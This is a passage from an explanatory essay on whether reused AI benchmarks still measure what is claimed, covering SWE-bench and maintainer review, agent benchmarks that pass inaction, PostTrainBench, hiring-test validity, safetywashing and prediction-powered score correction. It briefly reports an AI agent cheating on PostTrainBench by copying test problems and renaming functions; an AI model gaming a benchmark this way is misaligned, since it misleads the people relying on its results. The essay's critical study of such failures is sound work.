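The agents also had only one attempt at each item, while a human programmer normally revises a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. It also considers the tests useful for comparing models, but it objects to reading a score of 60% as the share of real issues an agent can resolve.

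### Faulty tests and overstated claims

A faulty test gives the wrong result on whether a patch fixes the issue without breaking anything. The test that requires `choose_plural` is one example. A sound test gives the right result, but it may not measure whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. If someone cites that result as evidence that the code is ready to use, the error is in the claim rather than the test.

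METR's maintainers gave reasons for their rejections, which helps show whether the tests were at fault. If they rejected a passing patch because it didn't fix the issue or broke other code, the tests had missed something they should have caught. The tests may have been sound if the maintainers objected only to poor code quality.

On METR's sample, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests with 60 patches, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Most of the improvement came from items that moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The higher test score is therefore evidence that more of the code works, but not that maintainers would accept much more of it.

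Repairing faulty tests won't fix an overstated claim about what a score means, and can make the overstatement larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent passes 70 of 100 items. The tests wrongly rejected 8 good patches and wrongly accepted 5 bad ones, so the agent fixed 73 issues. Maintainers would merge 45 of its patches. Perfect tests would raise the score to 73, which correctly counts the fixed issues but overstates the number of mergeable patches by 28 instead of 25.

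Even the maintainers' verdict covers only part of software engineering. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. An engineer also has to work out what users need, design larger systems and keep them running. Skill at writing small fixes probably helps with this other work, but it can't show how well an agent would do it.

In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The gap doesn't explain the slowdown by itself, because developers can correct the AI's mistakes as they work.

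### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Some benchmarks grade an agent by checking what it has changed, such as a booking in an airline's database. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid. The agent should refuse, which leaves the booking unchanged. A grader that checks only the booking will also pass an agent that never replies. The same check works well when the customer is entitled to a refund, because the agent then has to change the booking to pass.

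*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. An agent that scored 45% on those tasks would have done only 7 percentage points better than one that did nothing. The study found flawed tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks and flawed grading of outcomes also in seven, including model graders that made arithmetic mistakes.

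Many agent benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer. Caban cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people from four countries on retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

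Caban argues that such problems multiply, and writes this as

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

where V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ that of the simulated users and V₃ that of the grading. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the "valid signal", the whole evaluation keeps at most 42%.

Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem. It is a useful reminder that careful grading can't make up for badly designed tasks. But it is unclear what 42% of a valid signal would mean to someone using the score, and errors don't always compound. In SWE-bench Pro, over-strict tests lower the scores and low-coverage tests raise them, so the errors partly cancel out in the total, although the individual marks are still wrong.

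Caban couldn't estimate V₃ for any of the four benchmarks he examined. Three grade by a fixed rule, so there is no second grader to compare against. The fourth uses a model grader, but its developers published no comparison between that grader and people. Unit tests have the same limitation, since running them again doesn't show whether the first verdict was right. METR avoided this problem by having maintainers judge the same patches.

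Caban surveyed 55 published papers on agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

### Old benchmarks as a test of AI research

Researchers now also use older benchmarks to grade agents. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out *post-training* on their own. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, the name of a benchmark, internet access and 10 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. It must find training data, write the training program and hand in a trained model.

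The agent's grade is the trained model's score on the benchmark. Each of four base models, with 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, is paired with each of seven benchmarks, for a total of 28 assignments. The benchmarks include GSM8K, AIME 2025, GPQA, HumanEval, in which a model completes short Python functions, and BFCL, which tests whether a model can call a program with the right inputs.

Each test measures a small model, but the results are used to make claims about the agent that trained it. Rank and colleagues want to track how far agents can automate AI research. Epoch AI goes a little further on its *PostTrainBench* page, saying that the final score "reflects broad post-training competence". According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI*, Rank and colleagues' paper won the best paper award at a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes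 better AI.

GSM8K can still work as a task for AI agents even if it measures mathematical reasoning poorly, because the agent's job is to raise the score and a program can check whether it has. How well the result supports a claim about the agent's research skill depends on how much of that skill the task requires.

Rank and colleagues combine the seven scores into a weighted average, with each benchmark's weight proportional to

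1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official model is the version that the small model's own developers post-trained. Benchmarks count for more when the gap between the official and base models is smaller, so AIME, with a gap of 27.5 points, counts about three times as much as BFCL, with a gap of 83.5 points. The table shows average scores over the four base models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the paper. The "better prompt" includes worked examples and leaves out the chat format, which base models handle badly.

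| Benchmark | Base model | Base model, better prompt | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| BFCL | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPQA | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| HealthBench (easier subset) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
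| HumanEval | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average rose from 7.5% to 23.2%, but about 60% of that gain came from BFCL and GPQA. GPQA scores rose because the base models had often failed to answer in the required format, and the trained models only reached the 25% expected from random guessing. The average after the agent's training was 5.1 points higher than with a better prompt and no training. BFCL alone contributed about 5.5 points to that lead, so the agent's training did slightly worse than the better prompt on the other six benchmarks combined.

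The training still has some value, since a model that answers properly without help from the prompt is more convenient to use. Rank and colleagues openly said they expected agents to get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They considered going above 30% the harder challenge. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a later system, has since reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

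Some agents beat the official models on single benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a version of Google's Gemma-3-4B that scored 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google's version also had to chat, write and reason, while the agent could train for BFCL alone. Rank and colleagues say this success doesn't mean agents can carry out the full post-training process.

Well-known public benchmarks also make cheating easier, because an agent with internet access can find the questions and answers. The rules forbid training on test items, and a model grader checks for violations. When it finds one, the agent gets only the base model's score. The grader flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for contamination in 12 of 84 runs. In one case, the agent had copied test problems and renamed the functions. Cheating is a separate problem from drift, and an agent that follows every rule can still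 get a high score without much research skill.

### Does copying a stronger model count as research?

The main criticism of PostTrainBench is that it rewards a narrow set of methods. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 suggests judging a benchmark by the simplest way to raise its scores. He thinks the simplest way on PostTrainBench is *distillation*, or training the small model on answers and reasoning written by a stronger one. This output is often free to download. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. This is hard to do for a 4-billion-parameter model in 10 hours on one chip.

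The agents' choices fit this criticism. In the original paper, every agent relied mainly on *supervised fine-tuning* (training on example answers). Only agents based on Claude used reinforcement learning, and only as a second step. By the time of shash42's post, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 had the best results, and he reports that both used distillation in most runs. He calls this a shortcut because it can't work at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. An AI system trying to improve on itself would have the same problem.

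Rank and colleagues, by contrast, list distillation, along with reinforcement learning and entirely new methods, among the things agents will probably need to match the official models, and they say the benchmark is meant to capture such improvements. They chose post-training because it is central to AI development and its results are easy to measure, and they left the methods open so that agents would have to plan the whole job. They acknowledge that their choice of benchmarks may favour certain strategies, and that 10 hours on one chip is unlike real post-training.

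Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives another argument for the benchmark. Most older tests have a maximum score that leading models soon reach, but on this one an agent can keep looking for better ways to train a model even after passing the official version's score of 51.1%.

Both sides have a point, because they are judging different claims. Companies do want small models that are good at one job, and copying a stronger model is a sensible way to make one. PostTrainBench is good evidence that an agent can make such a model cheaply and without supervision. It is much weaker evidence that an agent could improve the best existing models, because that takes methods the top-scoring agents have hardly needed. A version without access to stronger models' output would test that ability better, though agents would probably score much lower at first.

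Distillation also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If agents do well by copying the strongest available model, their scores can rise because somebody has published better material to copy. The increase from 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 could come partly from this and partly from a more capable agent. Running Opus 4.6 again with today's internet would help separate the two, because a more capable agent couldn't explain any increase in its score.

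## Whether every new use needs new evidence

When BLEU, FID, medical exams and software tests were reused for successor tasks, people drew stronger conclusions than the scores supported. These cases suggest a strict rule that nobody should put a benchmark to a new use without new evidence that its scores still mean what people claim.

1. A score supports a claim only through a chain of inferences, from answers to marks, from marks to performance on similar items, and from there to a capability or a decision.
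2. A new task, test-taker or claim changes at least one of those inferences.
3. Evidence for the old inference does not by itself support the changed one.

Each new use therefore needs its own evidence.

The first premise is the least controversial. Reporting only that a model got 940 of 1,000 items right involves no inference, but hardly anyone reports a score without drawing a conclusion from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions even for predicting how the model would do on more items of the same kind.

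The other two premises are easier to dispute. If the second is read literally, every new model is a new test-taker, so every leaderboard entry would need a validation study. The conclusion is also a little stronger than the premises allow. Old evidence that can't support the changed inference by itself might support it alongside a good reason to think the old and new inferences are alike. The educational testing standards allow for this, since they call for a rationale and require new evidence only if necessary. The main disagreement is about how often old evidence supports a new inference, and how anyone could know that it does.

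### One ability, many jobs

Personnel psychologists had the same disagreement about hiring tests. For more than 50 years, most of them believed in *situational specificity*, the idea that a test could predict job performance at one employer and fail at another because of unknown differences between the two. Under this view, each employer needed its own study comparing test scores with its workers' performance.

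In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed that these differences might not exist. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, set out the reasoning and the later evidence. Most of the studies were small, so their results would vary by chance even if a test worked equally well everywhere. The standard error of a correlation is about

(1 − ρ²) / √(N − 1)

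where ρ is the true correlation and N the number of people. Observed correlations between ability tests and job performance averaged about 0.20. With 70 workers, the standard error would be 0.12, so a study could easily report anything from −0.03 to 0.43.

If real differences between workplaces caused the variation, repeated studies in one workplace should agree. But in two investigations that Schmidt and colleagues cite, results from a single setting varied about as much as results from different settings usually do, and chance explained all of the variation. In three other projects, researchers used the same tests and performance measures at many organisations, and chance again explained all of the variation, on average.

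*Validity generalization* pools many studies to find out whether a test predicts performance across settings. It strongly challenges the premise that a new use always changes an inference, because two jobs with different titles may call on the same ability. It also suggests that demanding new evidence can do harm. For example, a company that by chance got a correlation of 0.02 from its 70 workers might give up a useful test.

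AI developers could make the same mistake. Suppose a team compares an old benchmark with expert judgement on ten models, and the true correlation is 0.7. The formula gives a standard error of 0.17, though this is only approximate for so few models. The team could find a correlation of 0.4 and reject a good benchmark, or find one of 0.9 and trust it too much.

Validity generalization showed that employers could rely on other people's evidence, because researchers had already compared the tests with job performance many times. But for most reused AI benchmarks, nobody has compared the score with a direct measure of the new task even once, so there are no results to pool.

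The pooled results were also too high. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired. If they used the test to choose them, the workers' scores vary less than the applicants' did, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that this adjustment had often been much too large. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores falls to 60% of its original size, and the correction raises the correlation by 67%. But most studies tested current employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so the right correction was generally below 10%.

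Researchers had taken a correction suited to one kind of study and applied it to another. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares the old and new estimates for cognitive ability tests. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Estimate | Correlation with job performance | How often the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker |
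|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary | 0.51 | 67% |
| Revised estimate from older studies | 0.31 | 60% |
| Studies from the 21st century | 0.23 | 57% |

Griebe and colleagues pooled 113 studies to get the figure for this century. They suggest the correlation fell because the older data came mostly from manufacturing jobs, whereas work now depends more on teamwork and dealing with people. If they are right, this is validity drift in hiring, because the jobs changed while the tests still measured the same ability.

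Part of the revision is still disputed. Oh, Le and Roth argue that bunching can matter in studies of current employees too. Sackett and colleagues reply that this happens only when employers hired very selectively on something very similar to the test, which they consider implausible for the typical study.

They also emphasise how much results vary between settings. Structured interviews, the best predictor on their list, have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, but the correlation ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. This may be because jobs, interview quality and what employers count as good performance all differ. They therefore still see value in local studies. For cognitive tests, the bottom of the same range is 0.13, so an employer can reasonably expect such a test to be of some use. Pooled evidence supports that modest claim much better than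 it supports a claim about how useful the test will be in a particular company.

### Rankings that carried over

Image classification offers the best evidence that an old result can support a new inference. Models did worse on the ImageNet test rebuilt by Recht and colleagues but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka also review two studies that moved further from the original. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) evaluated 16 ImageNet-trained models on other classification tasks and found almost the same ranking. Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) retrained six well-known learning algorithms on ImageNot, a separate image dataset, and found improvements similar to those on ImageNet.

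Salaudeen and Hardt trained new models on the new pictures, so their result concerns methods. It suggests that ImageNet helped researchers identify methods that work well in general, not only on its own photographs. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that a training method that improves results on several benchmarks also tends to help on a new, practical task.

Someone in 2015 who had chosen the best ImageNet method to classify a different set of photographs would probably have done well without a new study. But we know this only because researchers later ran the studies, which covered only image classification. An ImageNet classifier proved much less reliable for evaluating generated pictures.

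Even within classification, the evidence is mostly about how models rank. Their scores dropped sharply on new datasets and on slightly corrupted images. The size of one model's lead over another is also uncertain, because roughly 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label and the benchmark accepts only one. When experts listed every label that fit each image, the gains from one model to the next shrank.

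### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding and multiple-choice exams. They then tried to predict how a model would do on tasks it hadn't yet attempted.

Their method extends *item response theory*, which educational testers use to estimate ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. In the basic version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

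P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Krumdick and colleagues' version gives each model one general ability, which affects every question, and a few narrower ones.

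In each trial, they used 55 models to estimate the properties of the questions and treated the other ten as new. For each new model, a program picked 16 questions one at a time, choosing the most informative one given the answers so far. It then predicted the model's accuracy on 112 tasks from which it had seen none of the model's answers, with an average error below 7 percentage points. In a separate test, they used 16 questions from one task to predict accuracy on the rest of that task, and the average error was still about 5.5 points. The predictions therefore seem to have been surprisingly little worse for unseen tasks.

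This doesn't refute the view that a new task needs new evidence, because only the new model hadn't attempted the tasks. The other 55 models had answered their questions, and the program's difficulty estimates came from those answers. It couldn't have made a prediction about tutoring until somebody had observed many models teaching pupils and graded the results.

The study is better evidence about new models than about new tasks. Once researchers have tried dozens of models on a task, they may be able to predict how the next one will do from only a few of its answers. Requiring a full study for every model would therefore be wasteful, unless the model works very differently from the earlier ones. Krumdick and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, except in a preliminary test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks, where predictions got no worse. Nearly all their tasks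 were short and had a clear right answer, and they warn that long tasks may need abilities their questions don't cover.

### Levels, thresholds and close comparisons

An average error of 7 points is small if the models being compared differ by 40 points, but large for many practical decisions. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 8.8 points, so a model with a predicted accuracy of 85% has about a 28% chance of falling short of a company's 80% requirement.

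Comparisons between similar models are harder still. If the method predicts that one model will beat another by 5 points, and the two errors are independent, the predicted order is wrong about a third of the time. For a predicted lead of 20 points, it is wrong about 5% of the time. The order may be right more often than this, because the method could overestimate both models on the same task, and shared errors don't affect the order.

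ImageNet has a similar problem with thresholds. If every model's score dropped by 12 points, their ranking would stay the same, but a model that scored 94% would fall to 82% and miss a 90% requirement. METR's maintainers likewise accepted far fewer patches than the SWE-bench tests passed, although METR still considers those tests useful for comparing models.

Evidence that a benchmark's ranking of models carries over to a new task doesn't justify quoting the old score as a success rate on that task. A high overall rank correlation is also weak evidence about the order of the top few models. Buyers and regulators often care only about the success rate or how those top models compare.

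### Tests of different things that rank models alike

Krumdick and colleagues could predict so much from so little because a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance in their data. If most benchmarks measure one general ability, reusing a benchmark for a new task seems safer, because the task will probably draw on the same ability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, grouped 56 benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. Using 53 models, they tested whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked models alike, and whether benchmarks for different concepts ranked them less alike. Both tests come from a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959 for assessing convergent and discriminant validity. Desai and colleagues left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis,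 four because most models had similar scores and four because formatting problems distorted the results.

Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed with one another, but reasoning benchmarks often agreed just as closely with knowledge benchmarks. Of the four capability concepts, only summarisation was distinct from the others.

Individual answers showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted whether models would answer correctly on pairs of benchmarks, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. The gain was just as small for pairs that tested the same capability.

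A model that does well on one short reasoning test will probably do well on a short knowledge test too, which supports some reuse. But this overlap also weakens the common claim that such scores show a model is good at reasoning in particular. If the two kinds of test can't be told apart, a high score on either is evidence of general strength, not of a special skill.

The result also comes from a wide range of models, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters among the open ones. Desai and colleagues didn't separate general ability from narrower skills. As in the tutoring example, two skills can be correlated across such a range but not among models of similar strength. The uneven results of the commonsense benchmarks also showed that general strength has limits as a predictor.

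Safety benchmarks agreed much less. Even pairs on the same topic, whether bias, refusing harmful requests or detecting unsafe content, often had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several largely unrelated properties. If so, a good score on one bias benchmark is no reason to expect a good score on another.

The way a benchmark grades answers also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues compared three formats: multiple choice, free answers graded by exact match, and free answers graded by a model. Benchmarks with the same format tended to agree more than benchmarks with the same concept. When the researchers divided the benchmarks only into model-graded and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

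Checking a reused benchmark against another one can therefore mislead if both use a model grader, because the results may agree when the graders favor the same kinds of answers. Agreement with a test in a different format, or with people's judgement of finished work, would be less likely to be accidental.

### Safety scores that follow capability

General ability is a particular problem for claims about safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination that varied most across the models. It explained about 71% of the variance, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

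Two of the tests they examined are common measures of alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's goals. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a model, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Chatbot Arena, which uses visitors' votes, had a correlation of 0.62. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by that standard the two alignment tests looked much like capability tests.

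This isn't surprising, since people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. It becomes a problem when a company presents a higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. A company could raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

A high correlation between capability and benchmark scores doesn't prove that the benchmark measures only capability. Some kinds of safety may really improve as models get better, just as children's reading ability and height both increase with age. But the correlation undermines the claim that a safety method caused the improvement. Suppose models at a certain capability level usually score 70 on a safety test. A new model at that level scores 72, while the company's previous, weaker model scored 60. Greater capability would be expected to produce most of the 12-point gain, and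 at most about 2 points could be due to the new safety method.

Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, since random numbers would have a low correlation too.

Later evidence supports their concern but narrows it. In Desai and colleagues' study, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative. Refusal was different in that models that scored well for refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal, in which the right response is to help. Predicting models' answers required separate abilities for these two kinds of test more than for any other combination.

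The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. If that score rises, the model may have become less biased, or just better at noticing that the question gives too little information.

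This pattern doesn't always hold. OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, was clearly closer to other over-refusal tests than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately, so the findings don't depend only on older models.

### Whether the evidence is worth its cost

Even if a new use really does change an inference, checking it may cost more than it saves. Let p be the chance that a reused score is misleading, d the chance that a check would reveal this, L the loss from a wrong conclusion and k the cost of the check. If a revealed problem can be avoided entirely, the check is worthwhile when

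p × d × L > k

Suppose p is 0.3, d is 0.8 and the check takes 3 weeks of work. The check saves time on average only if a wrong conclusion would waste more than 12.5 weeks. A hobbyist choosing a model to sort holiday photos should skip the check, use the old benchmark and see what happens, but a hospital choosing a model to advise doctors should do the check first.

Similarly, in hiring, Sackett and colleagues found that tests designed for a particular job, such as work samples, tend to predict performance better than general ones. They still think an off-the-shelf cognitive test is worth considering when an employer must screen many people quickly or is hiring beginners who can't yet do the job. The correlation of 0.23 between cognitive test scores and job performance is weak, but the test can still be better than the alternatives available to the employer.

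The argument that new evidence takes too much work is weaker when many teams want to reuse a benchmark in the same way. If 30 teams share one 3-week check, each team's share is a tenth of a week, so a much smaller expected loss is enough to justify it. Validity generalization saved employers money in this way. Some of the data needed to do the same for AI already exists. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing time on powerful chips, then published every model's answers. The developer of a new benchmark could run some of the same models on it and see which existing tests it resembles. That wouldn't show whether any of those tests predicts useful work, but it would reveal when a supposed bias test behaves like a reasoning test.

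Another good argument for shared tests, apart from cost, is that laboratories couldn't compare results if each used its own specially validated test. ImageNet gave researchers a common target, and the best error rate on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that dropout and batch normalisation, which became important techniques for training neural networks, spread because they improved ImageNet results. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using a benchmark this way, even if its scores are poor guides to error rates elsewhere.

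That seems right for ImageNet, because its rankings did carry over to other classification tasks. But a shared test is useful only if it compares systems on something people care about. BLEU also gave dialogue researchers a common scale, but its scores were only weakly related to the quality of the replies.

A field can also keep a shared test while asking for evidence. A laboratory can publish its score on the old benchmark so that others can compare, and limit its claim to what earlier studies support. It needs new evidence only if it wants to claim more.

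### Which uses need new evidence

The rule that every new use needs new evidence is therefore too strict. Existing evidence can be enough when it covers similar tasks, similar systems and the same kind of claim. For example, it is reasonable to use ImageNet results to choose between a strong and a weak classifier for another set of ordinary photographs, or to estimate a new language model's results on a short question-answering task from a few of its answers if many comparable models have already done the task. Others have already studied both kinds of inference, even if the person using the score hasn't.

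The case for requiring new evidence is much stronger when the new use depends on an exact level or a small difference. It also applies when a grading rule is used on answers it wasn't written for, or when a model takes a test whose meaning depends on facts about people. Claims about safety need evidence that capability alone doesn't explain the score. Long or open-ended tasks need their own evidence because the successful predictions so far come almost entirely from short questions.

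A familiar use can also need new evidence when training changes. Even if GSM8K scores had predicted tutoring quality well for 50 models, a company could not safely rely on them for a new model it had trained heavily on word problems. It could still use GSM8K to rule out a model that solves only 40% of the problems, but to choose between its own model at 94% and a competitor's at 92%, it would have to compare how well they teach.

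## How to check, correct or retire a reused benchmark

A company that wants to choose a homework tutor by exact-match scores can check whether those scores are good enough for the purpose. It needs a few teachers to grade a sample of tutoring replies, and it needs to decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the scores.

### A check in six steps

1. Write down the new claim. "This model is a good tutor" is too vague to check. "Teachers would be willing to send at least 60% of this model's replies to nine-year-olds" could turn out to be false.
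2. List what the new task demands, and mark which demands the old items and grading criterion cover.
3. Run trivial and blind baselines. A trivial baseline is a program that makes no real attempt at the task. A blind baseline is a model that doesn't see information the task should require.
4. Take a random sample of outputs on the new task and grade each one twice, by the old criterion and by a direct measure.
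5. Report the gap between the two results, with its margin of error.
6. Stop using the score for this claim if the gap is larger than a limit chosen before the grading began.

For GSM8K and tutoring, step 2 might produce this table:

| What a tutor has to do | Does GSM8K cover it? |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem | Yes |
| Find the mistake in a pupil's working | No, the items contain no pupils' work |
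| Explain a step in words a child understands | No |
| Let the pupil finish the last step | No, and exact match gives no marks for it |

The table shows what is missing but not how much it matters, since models that solve problems well may also explain well.

Baselines are a quick way to find crude failures. If a program that prints only the final number gets nearly full marks under exact-match scoring, the criterion doesn't require any teaching. If a model scores just as well when it can't see the pupil's working, the score is no evidence that it can find mistakes. This step would have exposed the agents that passed 38% of airline-booking tasks by doing nothing. Bean and colleagues also recommend separate tests for secondary skills, such as following a strict answer format, so that a formatting problem isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. A benchmark can pass all these tests and still be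 a poor guide to the new task, so step 4 matters most.

### Grading the same replies twice

The teachers shouldn't see the exact-match marks. It also helps to mix in some replies by human tutors. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches they reviewed, and without those patches METR would have mistaken all of the maintainers' strictness for faults in the models' work.

Suppose the teachers read 50 randomly chosen replies that passed exact match, and accept 30 of them. That is 60%, but with so few replies the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula in small samples, is

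(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from about 46% to 72%. The company now knows that many replies with the right number aren't good tutoring, but it can't yet say whether most of them are.

This sample also leaves out every reply that failed exact match. If 71% of all replies pass and teachers would accept 60% of those, about 43% of all replies are both correct and acceptable. The teachers might accept none of the other 29% or all of them, so the overall share could be anywhere from 43% to 72%, even before allowing for sampling error. A random sample of all replies avoids this problem. Here is an invented result for 100 of them:

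| | Teachers accept | Teachers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes exact match | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Fails exact match | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Exact match passes 70 replies and teachers accept 45, a gap of 25 points (95% interval roughly 14 to 36). Teachers rejected 30 replies in the top row, possibly because they gave the answer away, and accepted 5 in the second row that left the last step to the pupil.

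The company should publish the whole table, because opposite errors cancel out in the gap between the two pass rates. If exact match had wrongly passed 30 of the 100 replies and wrongly failed another 30, the gap would be zero even though the two gradings disagreed on 60 replies.

### Correcting a large score with a small sample

Suppose the company has also run exact match on another 1,000 replies, and 71% passed. Subtracting the 25-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 46%.

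Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method. They combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements:

estimate = average cheap grade in the large set − average of (cheap grade − expert grade) in the double-graded sample

In the example, the corrected score is 0.71 − (0.70 − 0.45) = 0.46. Survey statisticians already used this calculation, which they called the "difference estimator". It works no matter how biased the cheap grades are, but the basic version requires both sets of outputs to come from the same source, so replies to nine-year-olds can't be used to correct a score on replies to teenagers.

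The margin of error has two parts, one from the double-graded sample and one from the large set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for pass/fail grades, which is equivalent to

variance = (d − g²)/m + p(1 − p)/n

where d is the share of double-graded outputs on which the two gradings disagree, g is the gap, m is the number of double-graded outputs, p is the old criterion's pass rate and n is the size of the large set. In the example, d is 0.35 and g is 0.25:

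variance = (0.35 − 0.0625)/100 + (0.71 × 0.29)/1,000 ≈ 0.0031

The standard error is the square root of this, about 5.6 points, so the 95% interval around 46% is roughly 35% to 57%.

The teachers' 100 grades alone would have given 45%, with an interval of about 35% to 55%. The extra 1,000 marks therefore made the estimate slightly *less* precise, because exact match disagrees with the teachers so often. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the cheap grades a weight λ:

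estimate = expert average + λ × (cheap average in the large set − cheap average in the small sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the large set. The best λ in the example is about 0.37, which gives an estimate of 45% with a margin of 9 points. The 1,000 exact-match marks then improve the estimate about as much as 14 more grades from teachers would.

The saving is much larger when the two gradings mostly agree. If the old criterion had passed 50 of the 100 replies, including all 45 that the teachers accepted, the original method would be as precise as about 340 expert grades. Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar savings with real data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with a computer's classifications and 449 without them. When they treated the predictions as true, the resulting intervals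 missed the right value in all their applications.

The method is therefore least useful for a benchmark that has drifted badly. In that case, more expert grades help a team more than additional runs of the old test.

Researchers have started to use the method for AI evaluation. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to systems that rank documents, and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that applies the correction to common statistical tests. It warns that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few human labels, and the software doesn't report results based on fewer than 15. Fifteen is a bare minimum, because with 15 double-graded replies and the example's rate of disagreement,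 the margin of error would be about 27 points.

### Why a new model needs a new correction

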